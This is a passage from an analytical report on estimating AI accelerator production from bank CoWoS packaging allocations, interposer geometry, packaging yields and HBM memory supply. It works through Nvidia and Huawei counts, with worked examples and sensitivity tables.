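- JPMorgan expected 700,000, according to the investor news feed iTiger.
- DigiTimes reported bookings of 800,000 to 850,000, according to Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*.

These figures may not measure the same thing. A booking reserves future capacity, and a customer can book more than it eventually uses.

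The allocations for smaller customers are less stable. An earlier Morgan Stanley table, reproduced in Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, gave the chip designer Marvell 75,000 wafers for 2025. The May 2026 version gives Marvell 15,000 and adds 60,000 for Annapurna, Amazon's chip design unit. The bank seems to have moved those wafers from Marvell to Annapurna. The world total hardly changed, but a count of Marvell's chips based on the earlier table would have been five times too high.

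Morgan Stanley attributes the allocation estimates in its tables to "our Asian supply chain checks", not to its analysts who cover the American chip companies. Such checks are usually conversations with suppliers. Some of the changes in the May 2026 note are based on specific orders. For example, the bank raised AMD's allocation after ASE received strong bookings for a server processor.

Expected chip demand also affects the banks' estimates. The bank's charts are titled "Global CoWoS capacity demand by key customer", and iTiger's summary of the JPMorgan note explicitly attributes a 4 percent increase in Nvidia's 2027 allocation to stronger demand for its Rubin chips. Banks probably use both supplier checks and demand forecasts, but they do not publish the interviews, the number of suppliers they spoke to, or how they resolve conflicts between a supplier's figure and their own sales forecast.

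A wafer allocation inferred from a sales forecast depends on the assumed selling price. Suppose a bank expects $200 billion of revenue from a chip that it prices at $40,000. It infers sales of 5 million chips and, at 14 packages per wafer, allocates about 357,000 wafers. A second analyst multiplies the 357,000 wafers by 14 and gets 5 million again. If the price is actually $50,000, the correct number is 4 million, and the packaging count repeats the error in the revenue count.

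An allocation can also include wafers that produce no AI chips. Of the 875,000 that Morgan Stanley assigns to Nvidia for 2026, 90,000 are for Vera, a central processor, and 60,000 are for a line labelled "Spectrum/CPX" with no shipments listed. The bank calculates the rest by multiplying wafers by chips per wafer:

| Nvidia chip, 2026 | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Implied chips |
|---|---|---|---|
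| H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.03 million |
| B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.46 million |
| Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.08 million |

The total is about 9.6 million, compared with the 5.4 million that Morgan Stanley expected in July 2025. The H200 line looks especially uncertain. The bank also assigns Nvidia 75,000 CoWoS-S wafers at Amkor, presumably the ones counted in that line. JPMorgan expected Amkor to package only 400,000 to 500,000 H200s in 2026, so the two banks' estimates differ by a factor of four.

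### How many packages fit on a wafer

The number of chips per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which neither TSMC nor the chip designers routinely publish. Epoch AI estimates that size from a layout of the logic dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres for each stack, and then calculates how many interposers of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.

Hopper has the simpler layout. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, describe the H100 as an 814-square-millimetre logic die surrounded by six memory positions, one of them filled with blank silicon in the 80-gigabyte version. They give the reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure, as 26 by 33 millimetres. If the die is 26 millimetres wide, it is about 31 millimetres long. With three memory stacks on each side and 2 millimetres in each direction for gaps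 and margins, the interposer measures 50 by 35 millimetres.

TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found that each of Blackwell's two logic dies is nearly reticle size. If the dies measure 26 by 32 millimetres each and sit side by side, with four of the eight memory stacks along each of two opposite edges, the interposer measures about 54 by 56 millimetres. That is 3.5 reticles, the size TSMC gives for its first CoWoS-L product.

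The table shows how many of each fit in a regular grid, leaving 3 millimetres unused around the edge of the wafer.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer | 50 × 35 mm | 54 × 56 mm |
| Area | 1,750 mm² | 3,024 mm² |
| Wafer area ÷ interposer area | 38 | 22 |
| Whole interposers that fit | 28 | 16 |
| Morgan Stanley's figure | 27 | 14 |

Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's area overestimates how many fit by more than a third, because rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. The number that fits also changes in jumps. Making the Blackwell interposer 1 millimetre longer and wider increases its area by less than 4 percent but reduces the number that fit from 16 to 14, which lowers the estimated chip count by 12.5 percent. A small error in a guessed dimension could therefore explain the whole difference between this layout and Morgan Stanley's figure.

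By the bank's figures, switching a wafer from Hopper to Blackwell cuts the number of packages from 27 to 14 but barely changes the number of logic dies, from 27 to 28, because each Hopper contains one die and each Blackwell contains two. An analyst who confuses dies with packages would therefore miss the drop. Even a count that distinguishes them will be too high if it assumes a Hopper-heavy product mix when production has already moved to Blackwell.

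Packages are still growing. TSMC (2026) is producing interposers of 5.5 reticles and plans one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about 10 large logic dies and 20 memory stacks. Even if shape did not matter, a wafer could hold at most five of the 14-reticle interposers, so an error of one package per wafer would change the count by at least a fifth.

### Packaging yield

CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L fail for different reasons. CoWoS-S uses one piece of silicon, only about 0.1 millimetres thick, as the interposer. Patel and colleagues explain that the interposer becomes more likely to crack or peel apart as it gets larger. The process works well at Hopper's size, where Epoch AI assumes a yield of 95 to 99 percent.

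Blackwell needed a larger interposer, so Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L, which replaces the large, fragile slab with layers of wiring in an organic material and embeds small silicon bridges where dies need very dense connections. But the assembler must now place the bridges very precisely, and the materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the package. In its study of B200 costs, Epoch AI allowed for a packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent.

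The first Blackwell chips had a serious yield problem in 2024, and accounts of its cause differ somewhat. 3D InCites relayed SemiAnalysis's suggestion that uneven expansion was warping the packages. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* described a design issue in the chip, which Nvidia reportedly fixed by changing the top layers of metal wiring and the contacts on the logic die. Both accounts could be true, because a change to the die could make it tolerate more stress in the package. Epoch AI considers the problem solved by late 2024.

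A count for 2024 that assumes mature yields will include Blackwells that TSMC scrapped. Chan and colleagues put CoWoS-L capacity at about 6,000 wafers a month at the end of the year. If that capacity had grown steadily from zero at mid-year, TSMC could have processed 18,000 wafers, enough for 270,000 packages at 15 per wafer. A 95 percent yield gives 256,500 working chips and a 65 percent yield gives 175,500. The difference is small compared with Nvidia's millions of Hoppers, but assuming the higher yield would make the 2024 Blackwell count 46 percent larger.

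Yield now seems to matter much less. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026) reports that in May 2026 TSMC vice-president Yuan Li-pen put the yield for 5.5-reticle packages above 98 percent. In August another vice-president, Jun He, gave the same figure and said some products reached 99 percent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). TSMC has an interest in advertising high yields, and it is unclear whether the figure covers every step through final testing. But if the figure is roughly right, an analyst who still assumed 90 percent would undercount chips by only about 8 percent.

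Morgan Stanley's calculation has no separate yield term. It multiplies 390,000 B300 wafers by 14 packages per wafer to get the 5.46 million chips in its table. Either the bank assumes every package is good, or the 14 includes only good packages. In the first case, a 90 percent yield would lower the count to 4.9 million.

### The delay before sale

Packaging starts roughly eight weeks before a chip is sold, with a plausible range of six to ten, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging for chips sold in one quarter to the quarter before and one-third to the same quarter. The delay matters most when capacity is growing quickly. On Epoch's straight-line estimate, TSMC could process about 149,000 wafers in the second quarter of 2025 and 173,000 in the third. Chips sold in the third quarter drew on about 157,000 wafers of capacity, so ignoring the delay would inflate that quarter's count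 by 10 percent.

The whole calculation for Nvidia in that quarter, with a round middle value for each uncertain input, looks like this:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, allowing for the delay | Two-thirds of Q2, one-third of Q3 | 157,000 wafers |
| Utilisation | 95 percent | 149,000 wafers |
| Nvidia's share | 60 percent | 90,000 wafers |
| Packages per wafer | 15, all Blackwell | 1.34 million packages |
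| Packaging yield | 90 percent | 1.21 million chips |

Epoch's revenue-based total for the quarter is 1.03 million chips. Part of the difference could be chips that Nvidia made but did not sell. Epoch estimates that 45 percent of the 700,000 H200s left in stock at the end of 2025, or 315,000, were finished in that quarter. At 27 chips per wafer and a 97 percent yield, they would have used about 12,000 wafers. Subtracting those wafers leaves enough for 1.05 million Blackwells, which is within 2 percent of the revenue-based total.

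That match is weak evidence, because other reasonable inputs would have given a different count. With utilisation of 85 to 100 percent, 14 to 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 85 to 95 percent, the same capacity gives 950,000 to 1.43 million chips before any correction for the H200s. The calculation also leaves out the 35,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley thinks other companies packaged for Nvidia during 2025. An analyst who already knew the revenue-based count could reach it by adjusting any of these inputs within its published range.

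## How does memory output become a chip count?

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make 97 percent of the world's HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). These companies do not consistently report their HBM revenue, let alone their output in gigabytes, so analysts estimate the supply either from dollar figures or from wafers and stacks.

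### Starting from HBM revenue

In the dollar version, an analyst estimates the value of all the HBM sold in a year, takes one chip company's share, and converts the money into gigabytes and then into chips:

chips made = HBM market × company's share × packaging yield ÷ (price per gigabyte × gigabytes per chip)

Epoch AI takes its annual market totals from Micron, which put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. For single quarters, Epoch works from one supplier at a time:

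HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

SK Hynix reports its revenue from DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM. It said that HBM made up about 30 percent of that revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and reached nearly $2 billion two quarters later. The market shares are estimates by the research firm Counterpoint.

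An error in a supplier's market share changes the estimate of the whole market more when the supplier is small. Suppose Micron earned $2 billion from HBM in a quarter. If its share was 20 percent, the whole market was $10 billion, and if its share was 25 percent, the market was $8 billion. For a supplier with $6 billion of HBM revenue, raising the share from 60 to 65 percent lowers the market estimate only from $10 billion to $9.2 billion. SK Hynix is the better starting point in this respect, but its HBM revenue is estimated from a rounded percentage. If "40 percent" was really 38, the estimate is 5 percent too high.

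Epoch's quarterly figures rise from $4.9 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth, when Chinese companies were stocking up before new US export controls, and then fall to $6.5 billion. Dividing the 2024 total by four would give $4.5 billion a quarter, 40 percent below Epoch's fourth-quarter figure. Epoch has more confidence in the annual totals than in the figure for any single quarter.

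### Nvidia's memory in 2025

TrendForce estimated that Nvidia took 68 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, which would be $23.8 billion of the $35 billion market. At $15 per gigabyte, that would buy 1.59 billion gigabytes. Assuming a packaging yield of 95 percent and a round average of 200 gigabytes per chip (an H200 has 141 and a B300 has 288), this would be enough memory for about 7.5 million chips.

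Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 4.5 million chips that year. Part of the gap is real, because memory bought in 2025 also went into chips that Nvidia did not sell that year. These include the 700,000 H200s left in stock and many of the H20s it wrote off. Nvidia's January 2026 accounts also list $8.8 billion of partly finished products and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI assumes that AI chips account for 70 to 80 percent of this inventory and that about half of their raw materials are HBM. On those assumptions, Nvidia had roughly $1.4 billion of memory that it had not yet attached to anything, enough for about 450,000 chips.

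The price per gigabyte could explain just as much of the gap, even within Epoch's range of $10 to $20.

| Price per gigabyte | Nvidia chips from $23.8 billion of HBM |
|---|---|
| $10 | 11.3 million |
| $15 | 7.5 million |
| $20 | 5.7 million |

The highest count is twice the lowest, with every other input held fixed. Epoch narrows the range by pricing each generation of HBM separately, but this requires knowing how much of each generation Nvidia bought. Raising the average memory per chip from 200 to 220 gigabytes also lowers the middle count to 6.9 million.

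Nvidia's share of the market is also hard to establish independently. Epoch's figure is 69 percent, close to TrendForce's, but Epoch calculated it by multiplying its estimated Nvidia chip counts by the memory in each chip. Putting that 69 percent into the formula with Epoch's prices would mostly reproduce Epoch's chip counts.

### Memory prices in 2026

A fixed price per gigabyte was a reasonable simplification while memory prices were fairly stable, but they no longer are. AI companies' demand for HBM led memory makers to move production away from ordinary DRAM, and AI Frontiers reports an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026, Chinese chip makers were passing on the higher cost of HBM. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000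 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with its Ascend 950DT chip, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent.

None of these figures is a price per gigabyte of HBM, and ordinary DRAM prices can rise faster or slower than HBM prices. If the true HBM price is $22.50 per gigabyte but an analyst still uses $15, the analyst would convert $10 billion of HBM revenue into 667 million gigabytes instead of 444 million and overestimate the chip count by 50 percent. The analyst would conclude that chip production had grown with HBM revenue, even if suppliers had shipped no more memory than before.

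High memory prices can also lead chip designers to put less memory on each chip. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, to carry 1,024 gigabytes. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia has since explored versions with as little as 192 gigabytes, and now uses 256 in its forecast. The same memory output is enough for four times as many chips at 256 gigabytes each as at 1,024.

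### Starting from wafers and stacks

The physical version avoids prices but needs more yields. Patel and colleagues describe the process. The memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of tiny vertical holes through them, and fills the holes with metal. These connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and signals up the stack. The maker then bonds 8 or 12 memory dies on top of a base die. The calculation follows the same order:

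stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stack yield ÷ memory dies per stack

chips made = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Here die yield means the fraction of memory dies that work, and stack yield is the fraction of stacks that survive bonding.

Suppose a company processes 10,000 wafers with 500 memory dies on each. If 60 percent of the dies work, it has 3 million good dies, enough for 375,000 eight-die stacks. A stack yield of 92 percent leaves 345,000 working stacks. If each AI chip uses eight stacks and 80 percent of packages work, the result is 34,500 chips. Lowering the die yield to 50 percent reduces this to 28,750.

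Taller stacks have lower yields because every bond has to work. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-die stacks and 89 percent of twelve-die stacks survive. At 95 percent per bond, these figures fall to 66 and 54 percent. In practice, tall stacks have lower yields than this calculation implies, because small misalignments that would be harmless in a few layers add up. But Patel and colleagues think memory makers lose more yield making the dies than stacking them, partly because it is hard to deliver enough power through the vias.

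The chip count also depends on which wafers an analyst includes. The industry usually quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, because the tools that make the vias are the main limit on converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. But the top die of each stack needs no vias, so in an eight-die stack, one memory die can come from a wafer that used no TSV capacity. Treating TSV wafers as the whole supply would then undercount the stacks by an eighth. Starting from ordinary DRAM output would overcount them by more, because HBM dies have to leave room for the vias. SK Hynix's DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, stores 85 percent more data per square millimetre than its HBM3.

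Timing matters more in a memory count than in a packaging count. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip. This delay makes a large difference for CXMT, China's largest memory maker, because it is expanding HBM production from almost nothing. SemiAnalysis, the firm where Patel and colleagues work, estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch assumes CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, then applies the five-month delay. These two choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

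Epoch uses a similar model for Nvidia's output in 2026. It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of worldwide wafer starts and assumes that Nvidia gets 52 percent of the HBM. Its median estimate is 5.9 million Nvidia chips, compared with the 9.6 million implied by Morgan Stanley's packaging figures. The 52 percent is below Nvidia's 69 percent share in 2025, but the two shares may not be comparable. Nvidia buys a lot of the newest and most expensive memory, so its share of spending could exceed its share of output. If Nvidia did get 69 percent of the output, the same calculation would give 7.8 million chips.

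### Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory

Memory is especially useful for estimating Huawei's production, because Huawei does not report revenue from its Ascend AI chips and outsiders know little about its packaging capacity. Its main chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which holds 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. The older 910B holds 64 gigabytes in four stacks.

Most of that memory came from abroad. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Chinese companies obtained 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement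 and 7 million after it. The two accounts probably draw on one original estimate, so they should not count as separate findings.

Both accounts conclude that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is 13 million divided by eight, with no allowance for packages that fail. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the number is 1.3 million.

Epoch AI allows for failures when it estimates how much memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes 16 gigabytes per stack, attributes 80 percent of the stockpile to Huawei, and subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

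| Step | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million |
| Huawei's 80 percent | 166.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, at 80 percent yield | −24 million |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, at 80 percent yield | −97.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 44.8 million |

At the same yield, 44.8 million gigabytes is enough memory for 280,000 more 910Cs. Both 80 percent figures are assumptions, and modest changes to them have large effects.

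| Huawei's share | Packaging yield | 910Cs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
| 80% | 70% | 150,000 |
| 70% | 70% | 36,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 410,000 |

The result is so sensitive because it is the difference between two much larger numbers. Huawei's part of the stockpile could make 1.04 million 910Cs, and the chips Huawei had already made used as much memory as 760,000 910Cs. Lowering the share from 80 to 70 percent cuts the 1.04 million by an eighth, or 130,000, but nearly halves the remainder. A 70 percent yield is also plausible, since AI Frontiers uses it for Chinese AI chips.

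The subtraction also links the estimates for the two years. If Huawei made 100,000 fewer 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch estimates, it had memory for 100,000 more in 2026. The stockpile therefore constrains the two-year total better than the count for either year.

Epoch then adds HBM that entered China illegally in 2025, which it thinks saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs. The evidence comes from the monthly revenue filings of CoAsia and Faraday, two companies that allegedly supplied Samsung HBM to China. According to Patel and colleagues, the companies shipped the HBM attached to non-functional chips. Export rules restricted loose HBM stacks more tightly than memory already built into a chip, and buyers could remove the HBM after it arrived.

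Epoch treats the companies' revenue above its normal level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by $15 per gigabyte, and assumes 80 percent of the memory went to Huawei. Working backwards from 150,000 chips, with an 80 percent packaging yield, gives about $450 million of unusual revenue. If the smugglers charged $20 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough memory for only about 112,000 chips. Some of the revenue could also have been unrelated to HBM. Epoch calls this part of the estimate highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario.

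### Competing estimates for 2025

Epoch AI collected the main estimates of Huawei's 2025 production.

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bloomberg | | About 300,000 | |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch combined the other figures and gave SemiAnalysis the most weight on the 910C because its analysis was the most detailed. Epoch's estimate is therefore not separate evidence for SemiAnalysis's.

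A difference in yield could account for the gap between Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's chip counts. If the estimate of 805,000 chips is based on 80 percent of packages working, a yield of 70 percent would lower it to 704,000. But the two estimates also differ in their mix of chips. The chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate contain 39 percent more HBM than those in Bernstein's (93 million gigabytes against 67 million), while the chip counts differ by only 15 percent.

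The stockpile does not show which figure is right, because Huawei had enough memory for either. It does limit production to about a million 910Cs without smuggled memory. This limit is more informative than a count of logic dies, because Huawei could not finish many of the chips for lack of HBM. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC to make enough logic in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs.

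Yield alone is a poor explanation for the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips. Packaging yield would have to be 20 percent instead of 80 to lower the count from 805,000 to 200,000. A difference in which chips were counted is a more promising explanation, but a count of chips made entirely within China's supply chain would probably be far below 200,000, because Huawei was relying on Korean memory. The department may instead have counted chips whose logic dies were made in China, regardless of where the memory came from.

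A rough calculation supports this. Huawei had obtained logic dies from TSMC through shell companies. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites an estimate of more than 2 million from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so SemiAnalysis's figures for 2024 and 2025 together require about 2 million dies in working chips. If 20 percent of 2 million TSMC dies were lost in packaging, 1.6 million would remain, and SMIC would have to supply the other 400,000, enough for 200,000 910Cs.

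The exact match is partly luck. Patel and colleagues put the TSMC stock at 2.9 million dies, which would have covered both years without any dies from SMIC. Even so, the calculation shows that the figures of 200,000 chips with Chinese logic and 800,000 chips in total could both be correct.

Revenue is another reason to doubt that 200,000 is the total. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report, from unnamed sources, that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. That is $37,500 per chip if Huawei sold 200,000, roughly what Nvidia charges for a B200, and about $9,400 if it sold 800,000. The revenue might include servers and other equipment, but these would have to make up most of it for the lower count to be plausible.

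### The forecast of 1.5 million for 2026

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpile, including the part saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

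The total is 1.5 million, and Epoch notes that this closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

Half of Epoch's total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a reported Huawei plan rather than a memory estimate. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, attributes the number to two insiders. If the *Journal*'s figure is also Huawei's own expectation, it presumably includes the same plan for the 950PR. Epoch estimated the other 750,000 chips itself, so the comparison can test only those.

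It is a weak test even of those. If Huawei's share of the stockpile were 70 percent instead of 80, Epoch's estimate of 910Cs would fall from 430,000 to about 300,000. The total would still be 1.37 million, which most people would also call close to 1.5 million. Both numbers are also forecasts, so their agreement is little evidence of how many chips Huawei will have shipped by the end of December.

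Memory-based estimates also have trouble with chips that lack HBM, such as the 950PR. RTHK reports that it uses traditional DDR memory. Epoch thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power kind common in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic to be HBM. Either way, a count based on HBM would miss half of Huawei's chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models and predicted that, without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Huawei responded to the shortage by designing a chip for the stage of running a model that depends least on fast memory.

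RTHK also mentions a premium version with HBM. If that version is a variant of the 950PR, some of the 750,000 chips need HBM that Epoch has assigned to other chips. If it is the 950DT and the insiders included it in their 750,000, Epoch has counted some 950DTs twice.

Forecasts of China's HBM output vary widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so even the low end of that range again assumes that no packages fail. AI Frontiers expected Chinese makers to produce 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 chips with eight stacks each at a 70 percent yield. That figure is correct only if "dies" means finished stacks. If it means single memory dies, stacked eight high, 7 million would make about 77,000 chips at the same yield.

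Epoch's 240,000 chips are 950DTs, which use only four memory stacks each, fewer than a 910C. Epoch assumes that Huawei uses the 96-gigabyte version this year. With the 144-gigabyte version, the same amount of memory would be enough for 160,000 chips. Even 160,000 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. Without the 240,000 chips, Epoch's total would fall to 1.26 million.

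In autumn 2025, The Japan Times reported that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. The 910C and both versions of the 950 contain two logic dies each, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 of these chips. The report therefore doesn't support a count of 1.5 million chips, even though the two figures are close.

**Revenue in 2026.** The *Financial Times* report put Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year at about $12 billion, or $8,000 per chip if it ships 1.5 million. That average is close to the 950PR's planned price of 50,000 yuan, or about $7,500. But at that price, the 950PRs would bring in $5.6 billion, leaving $6.4 billion for the other chips. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of those would account for the entire remainder, with no revenue left for 430,000 910Cs.

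Timing and price changes could explain the discrepancy. The $12 billion figure was based on orders Huawei had received by the spring, mostly for the 950PR. Huawei planned to launch the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, so it may receive much of the revenue from that chip in 2027. It has also raised prices since the spring. But because prices have changed so much, dividing $12 billion by a plausible average price could give anywhere from 1 million chips, at $12,000 each, to 1.5 million, at $8,000 each.

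## Which inputs do the routes share, and which way does each push the count?

The three formulas share few inputs directly. Packaging yield is a term in both the packaging and the memory formula, and all three counts need a product mix. Most of the other links are indirect, because analysts often work out one input from another. For example, if an analyst estimates a chip's selling price from its production cost, the revenue count depends on the price of HBM.

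The table shows how each count changes when an analyst assumes a higher value for one input and keeps the rest the same. A plus sign means the count rises, and a minus sign means it falls. A direct input is in the formula or sets an average used in it. An indirect input matters only if the analyst uses it to estimate something in the formula.

| Input, if assumed higher | Revenue | Packaging | Memory |
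|---|---|---|---|
| Selling price | Direct − | Indirect − | Indirect − |
| Logic die yield | Indirect + | Absent | Absent |
| Packaging yield | Indirect + | Direct + | Direct + |
| Logic die size | Indirect − | Indirect − | Absent |
| Interposer size | Indirect − | Direct − | Absent |
| HBM price per gigabyte | Indirect − | Absent | Direct − |
| Memory per chip | Indirect − | Indirect − | Direct − |
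| Mix: more Blackwells, fewer Hoppers | Direct − | Direct − | Direct − |
| Mix: more B300s, fewer B200s | Direct − | About zero | Direct − |
| Customer's share of packaging or HBM | Indirect − | Direct + | Direct + |
| Delay between packaging and sale | Absent | Direct − | Direct − |
| Chips made but not sold | Absent | Direct − | Direct − |

The memory column assumes the estimate starts from HBM revenue. Starting from memory wafers instead removes the HBM price but adds the yield of the memory dies, which is unrelated to the yield of logic dies. The minus signs for the delay apply while supply is growing. The last row applies when estimating how many chips a company sold rather than how many it made.

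### When an error shows up as disagreement

Comparing the counts shows only how much they differ from each other, not how far each is from the true number. If a wrong input makes one count 15 percent too high and another 10 percent too high, they differ by less than 5 percent, which an analyst may attribute to rounding.

An error is much easier to notice when it moves two counts in opposite directions. AMD's MI300X has 192 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch AI puts the MI300X's price at $12,500, half that of the H100. Suppose an analyst counting several companies' chips together assumes that a fifth are MI300Xs, but all of them are H100s. The revenue count comes out 11 percent too high because the assumed average price is too low, while the memory count comes out 22 percent too low because the assumed average memory is too high. The gap between the two counts will probably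 lead the analyst to look for the mistake.

Errors in an input that only one route uses are also easy to notice. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* (2023) reported that TSMC would process another 10,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia, and calculated that this would mean about 600,000 more chips at "60-ish" per wafer. Sixty is roughly the number of H100 logic dies on a logic wafer. A packaging wafer also has to hold the memory, and at Morgan Stanley's figure of 27 packages per wafer, 10,000 wafers make at most 270,000 chips. Only the packaging route uses the number of chips per wafer, so either of the other counts could have exposed the mistake.

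### An example in which all three counts agree

Suppose a company sells only B200s, and an analyst has the following figures:

- **Revenue:** $96 billion ÷ $32,000 per chip = 3.0 million chips
- **Packaging:** 215,000 wafers × 15 packages per wafer × 93 percent = 3.0 million chips
- **Memory:** $9.29 billion of HBM × 93 percent ÷ (192 gigabytes × $15) = 3.0 million chips

The revenue, wafer count, HBM spending and packaging yield are invented, with values chosen to make the counts agree. The other inputs are close to published ones. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, and $15 per gigabyte is Epoch AI's central estimate. The $32,000 price comes from Epoch's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, and gives a gross margin of about 80 percent at the $6,400 production cost. Epoch's market-based price range for the B200 starts slightly higher, at $33,000.

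Fifteen packages per wafer also looks reasonable, since it is between Morgan Stanley's 14 and the 16 that fit in the Blackwell layout described earlier. That layout assumed an interposer of about 3,000 square millimetres. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance* gives the maximum size of a CoWoS interposer at the time as 2,831 square millimetres, and lists the B200 among the products that used this capacity. AnandTech's *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors* gives the same limit, expressed as 3.3 reticles. Sixteen interposers of that size would also fit on a wafer if they are nearly square.

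Packaging costs give another rough check on how many packages fit on a wafer. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, or $1,133 per package if 15 fit. Its separate estimate of the B200's packaging cost, which starts from TSMC's packaging revenue, is $1,100. This is close to $1,133 but does not rule out 14 or 16 packages per wafer, which would give $1,214 and $1,063 per package.

### Yields and the price of memory

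The next table shows the counts, in millions of chips, that result from changing one assumption at a time. Revenue has two columns because the indirect links work only if the analyst builds the price from costs. In the cost-based column, the B200 costs $6,400 to make, including $2,880 for memory and an assumed $900 for the logic dies, and the margin stays at 80 percent. Failed packages raise the cost of both the memory and the dies.

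| Assumption changed | Revenue, market price | Revenue, price built from costs | Packaging | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Die yield 40 percent instead of 60 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Packaging yield 80 percent instead of 93 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| HBM at $20 per gigabyte instead of $15 | 3.00 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

**Die yield.** Every AI chip needs working logic dies, but an analyst with a good count of packaging wafers or memory does not need to know what share of dies work, because TSMC discards the faulty ones before packaging. Outsiders know this share poorly, and Epoch AI uses a range of 40 to 70 percent for the B200.

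Die yield affects the revenue count only when the chip's price is estimated from production costs. Even then, the effect on the B200 is modest, because the logic dies make up less than 15 percent of its production cost. Raising the yield from the bottom of Epoch's range to the top raises the count from 2.79 million to 3.07 million. Die yield therefore does affect the revenue count for Google's TPUs, but Epoch prices Nvidia's chips mainly from market reports, so a mistake about their die yield should have very little effect on any of the three counts.

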